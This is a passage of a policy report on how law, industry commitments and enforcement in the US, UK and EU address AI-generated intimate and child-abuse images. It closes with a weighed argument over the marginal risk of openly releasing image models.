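Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022 and deleted the page in late August 2024 without giving a public reason. Eight months before the deletion, Thiel had urged platforms to stop offering the model, but that doesn't establish why Runway removed the page.

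Another Hugging Face account soon posted a copy, described on its page as a mirror of Runway's and not connected with the company. Software that downloaded the model from the old address had to be given a new address, but the model remained easy to get, and Alam and colleagues used it in 2025 to test eleven erasure methods.

The removal did not end access to the model, and nobody has measured whether fewer people used it for abuse afterwards. Thorn still named models based on 1.5 as offenders' favourites about three months after the removal, but its observations may date from earlier. Hotlines don't publish counts by model.

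Removing the mirror too would make the model harder for newcomers to find. It would not affect the many people who already have 1.5, or the thousands of user-made models that contain modified versions of its weights.

### The child-safety commitments of 2024

In April 2024, ten companies signed principles written by Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that works on responsible technology. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. They promised to keep CSAM out of their training data, to evaluate models for child safety before release, and to stop their services from spreading tools made for abuse.

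Stability AI is the signatory most relevant to open image models, and Civitai is the most relevant to sharing them. Runway was not among the original ten signatories, and Black Forest Labs launched a few months later.

The principles are voluntary and carry no penalty for companies that break them. The published record is mainly progress reports based on what companies disclose. Civitai agreed to report every three months and OpenAI every year. Outsiders can learn from such reports that a company has introduced a check, but not how much abusive material gets past it.

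Outside evidence is also inconclusive. The *Monet* survey found models advertised for sexual content involving minors, but to judge a signatory's record, we would need to know how many such models it received and how quickly it removed them.

The promise to evaluate models was also hard to keep in Britain, where the law left even well-meaning companies with only indirect tests.

### Which laws reach the image, the model or the site

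Laws on abusive images have long punished the people who make or share them. Newer laws also target tools and the companies that supply them. The position in early December 2026 is as follows:

| Law | What or whom it reaches | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, publication offence | People who publish NCII or threaten to | In force since May 2025 |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | Sites that host users' content | In force since May 2026 |
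| UK offence of creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult | The person who makes or requests the image | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| UK offences on intimate image generators | People who make or supply nudify tools | Apparently in force |
| UK offence on CSA image-generators | The model, and people who make, adapt, possess or supply it | Not in force in August 2026; no clear sign of a start since |
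| EU AI Act ban | Companies that supply AI systems, and some users | In force since 2 December 2026 |

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

US federal law makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of a person without their consent, whether the image is real or generated. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. For generated images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it.

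The offence concerns publishing and threatening to publish. Someone who makes a fake nude of an adult and keeps it doesn't commit it.

Separately, sites must give people a way to report non-consensual intimate images (NCII), including deepfakes, and must remove the images and any copies within 48 hours, according to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) notice reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). Victims can complain to the FTC if a site doesn't comply.

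A model-sharing site probably counts as a covered platform, because users supply its content. But the duty applies to images, and a LoRA is not an image. A woman could have a fake nude of herself removed from the page advertising a model of her likeness, while the model stayed available. Civitai cited the Act when it banned likeness models, so the Act may have influenced the ban even though it didn't require one.

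Some American states go further. Minnesota has banned nudification technology itself, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Mike Masnick, who strongly condemns nudify apps, argues at Techdirt that the law is far too broad and clearly violates the right to free speech. Any ban on tools in the United States faces this difficulty, because a broader definition covers more lawful software and speech.

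### British offences on images and tools

Britain punishes making fake intimate images as well as publishing them. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought the offences of creating or requesting such an image of an adult into force on 6 February. The offences apply to anyone who makes or requests the image, whichever model they use.

The offence most relevant to fine-tuning, in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, is making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "thing" for creating CSA images. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so it can be a LoRA file of a few megabytes. The maximum sentence is five years.

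Whether the offence applies depends on the tool's purpose. A general image model can produce CSAM even if nobody made it for that use, and the government promises in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The offence is aimed at people who optimise a model for abuse, for example by training it on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child.

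Proving an abusive purpose should be easy for a model trained on abuse images and shared in an offenders' forum. It would be harder if someone combined a LoRA trained on innocent photographs of a child with a lawful adult pornography model, because neither file need have an abusive purpose on its own. Combining them for abuse might count as adapting a tool, but police would first have to find out about it.

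People who receive such a tool unasked have a defence if they get rid of it within a reasonable time. Anyone accused of possessing or supplying a tool also has a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. A site that stores users' files is safe from prosecution if it didn't know about the tool when the user uploaded it and removes it promptly after finding out. Hugging Face would therefore have to act on a specific report, but the offence doesn't require it to inspect every upload.

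The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also extends the offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to instructions for creating CSA images. Another new offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers people who run or moderate an online service intending to facilitate child sexual abuse, so carelessness alone is not enough.

On 25 August, the official text still marked all three measures as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers have to choose a starting date for the CSA image-generator offence in England and Wales. The Scottish and Northern Irish authorities separately choose the dates for the parallel offences there.

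The law firm DWF seems to contradict this, but the offences it lists on "image generators" are about intimate images. Its July note on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that only some provisions began on 29 June, and *Crime and Policing Act 2026 seven key policing changes now in force* includes these offences among the changes. They are probably the separate offences on nudify tools, for which the Home Office issued police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October.

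Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also includes a 48-hour removal duty for platforms, according to the government's summary. In November, the government announced that pornography sites would have to use technology to find CSAM and platforms would have to ban users who share it (DCMS, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material*, 2026).

### Authorised testing

Under the plan described in Briefly's *Tech companies and UK child safety agencies to test AI tools' ability*, the British government would authorise designated AI companies and child-safety organisations to test whether a model's safeguards prevent it from creating abuse images. These tests could give developers the direct evidence they lacked when they signed the 2024 principles.

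A test of the model as released would still not show how well its safety training withstands fine-tuning. To measure that, a tester would have to fine-tune a copy to produce abuse images. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes permission to possess a CSA image-generator, but making or adapting one is a separate part of the offence, and it is unclear whether testers will be allowed to do that. There don't yet seem to be any published results from authorised tests.

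### The European ban on nudify systems

The European Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" apps in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new AI Act text, which bars companies from marketing or deploying AI systems that create realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The text also bars the use of such systems, and a second clause covers CSAM. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

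The ban covers more than apps that advertise undressing. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, for example safe prompt design and abuse detection.

A hosted service can use both of those safeguards, but a user running the model on a home computer can remove them. If a developer relies instead on safety training in the weights, regulators will have to decide whether protection that a cheap LoRA can undo is adequate. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

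Open-weight developers can't avoid the ban by choosing a free licence, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited uses. But the Act distinguishes an AI system from an AI model, which needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A company that publishes a ready-to-run generator is therefore more clearly covered than a hobbyist who uploads only a LoRA. The Act also exempts people from users' obligations for purely personal, non-professional activity, so home users will mostly be subject to national criminal law instead.

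### What enforcement has achieved so far

The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, when the removal duty began. The letters show that the regulator is monitoring websites, but there seem to be no published figures on whether sites removed more images or whether the images stayed down.

A San Francisco case had a more visible effect. The city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites under existing law in August 2024, and reported in 2025 that ten of the sites had gone offline or were no longer accessible in California. The services may have continued elsewhere or under other names, and nobody tracked whether the sites' users stopped or switched to other tools.

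Prosecuting individuals is slow even where the law is clear. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how anonymity, difficulty getting data from platforms and international borders can hinder British investigations into images made with Grok. An image made on a home computer could be even harder to trace, because no company has a record of the prompt.

The IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but the new laws were too recent for this to show that they had failed. The European ban had not begun, Britain's main tool offences had barely started or not started at all, and the American removal duty had applied for only about six weeks. The count also depends on where analysts search, so a fall next year wouldn't prove that the laws worked.

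For most of these laws, nobody has measured the effect, and some are too new to measure. The European ban offers a good opportunity to do so because researchers can compare traffic to nudify services from EU countries with traffic from other countries before and after 2 December. They would need to account for people who hide their location.

### The argument over open release

People who defend open release often point out that abusers already have other tools. They argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could do without it. If people make 1,000 abusive pictures with a new model but would have made 900 of them with other tools, the release has added only 100.

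That calculation leaves out how harmful each picture is. Let $N$ be the number of abusive pictures made with the new model and $\sigma$ the share that people would otherwise have made with an older tool. If $h_{\text{new}}$ and $h_{\text{old}}$ are the average harm per picture, then the added harm is

$$N(1-\sigma)\,h_{\text{new}} + N\sigma\,(h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}})$$

If better realism makes each picture 20% more harmful and $h_{\text{old}}$ is 1, the 100 extra pictures add 120 units of harm and the 900 replacements add 180. These numbers are invented, but they show that a release can do most of its damage through people who already had a tool.

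A new model may seem to add little harm when it is compared with the models already available, but each release makes the models used for the next comparison more capable. Ten releases that each raise harm by 5% raise it by about 63% in total, so the choice of comparison matters.

A much better open model would probably increase the risk of CSAM, because a hosted model is a poor substitute for offenders who fear being identified. It is less clear whether it would increase the risk of fake nudes of classmates, since it would matter to most teenagers only if the services behind nudify apps adopted it.

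Open release also has benefits, though nobody has measured them on the same scale as the harms. Almost all the experiments on whether safety survives fine-tuning needed downloadable weights. Outsiders could not have tested ResAlign or exposed the weaknesses of IMMA on a model that stayed on a company's servers. Gated access could support some of this research, but the developer would then decide who could test its model.

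Small companies can build on open weights instead of training their own model, which costs far more than fine-tuning one. Users can keep private pictures on their own computers and make lawful art that a hosted service would refuse. They also don't lose their tools when a supplier changes its rules.

The available evidence does not settle the argument, but the case for caution is stronger for some models than for others. An open model no better than those already in circulation probably adds little risk, however weak its safety training. A model that is clearly better at generating realistic people, or that can undress someone from a single photograph, could add much more. Delaying the release of such a model gives its developer time to test it both before and after fine-tuning, and then decide whether to publish the weights.
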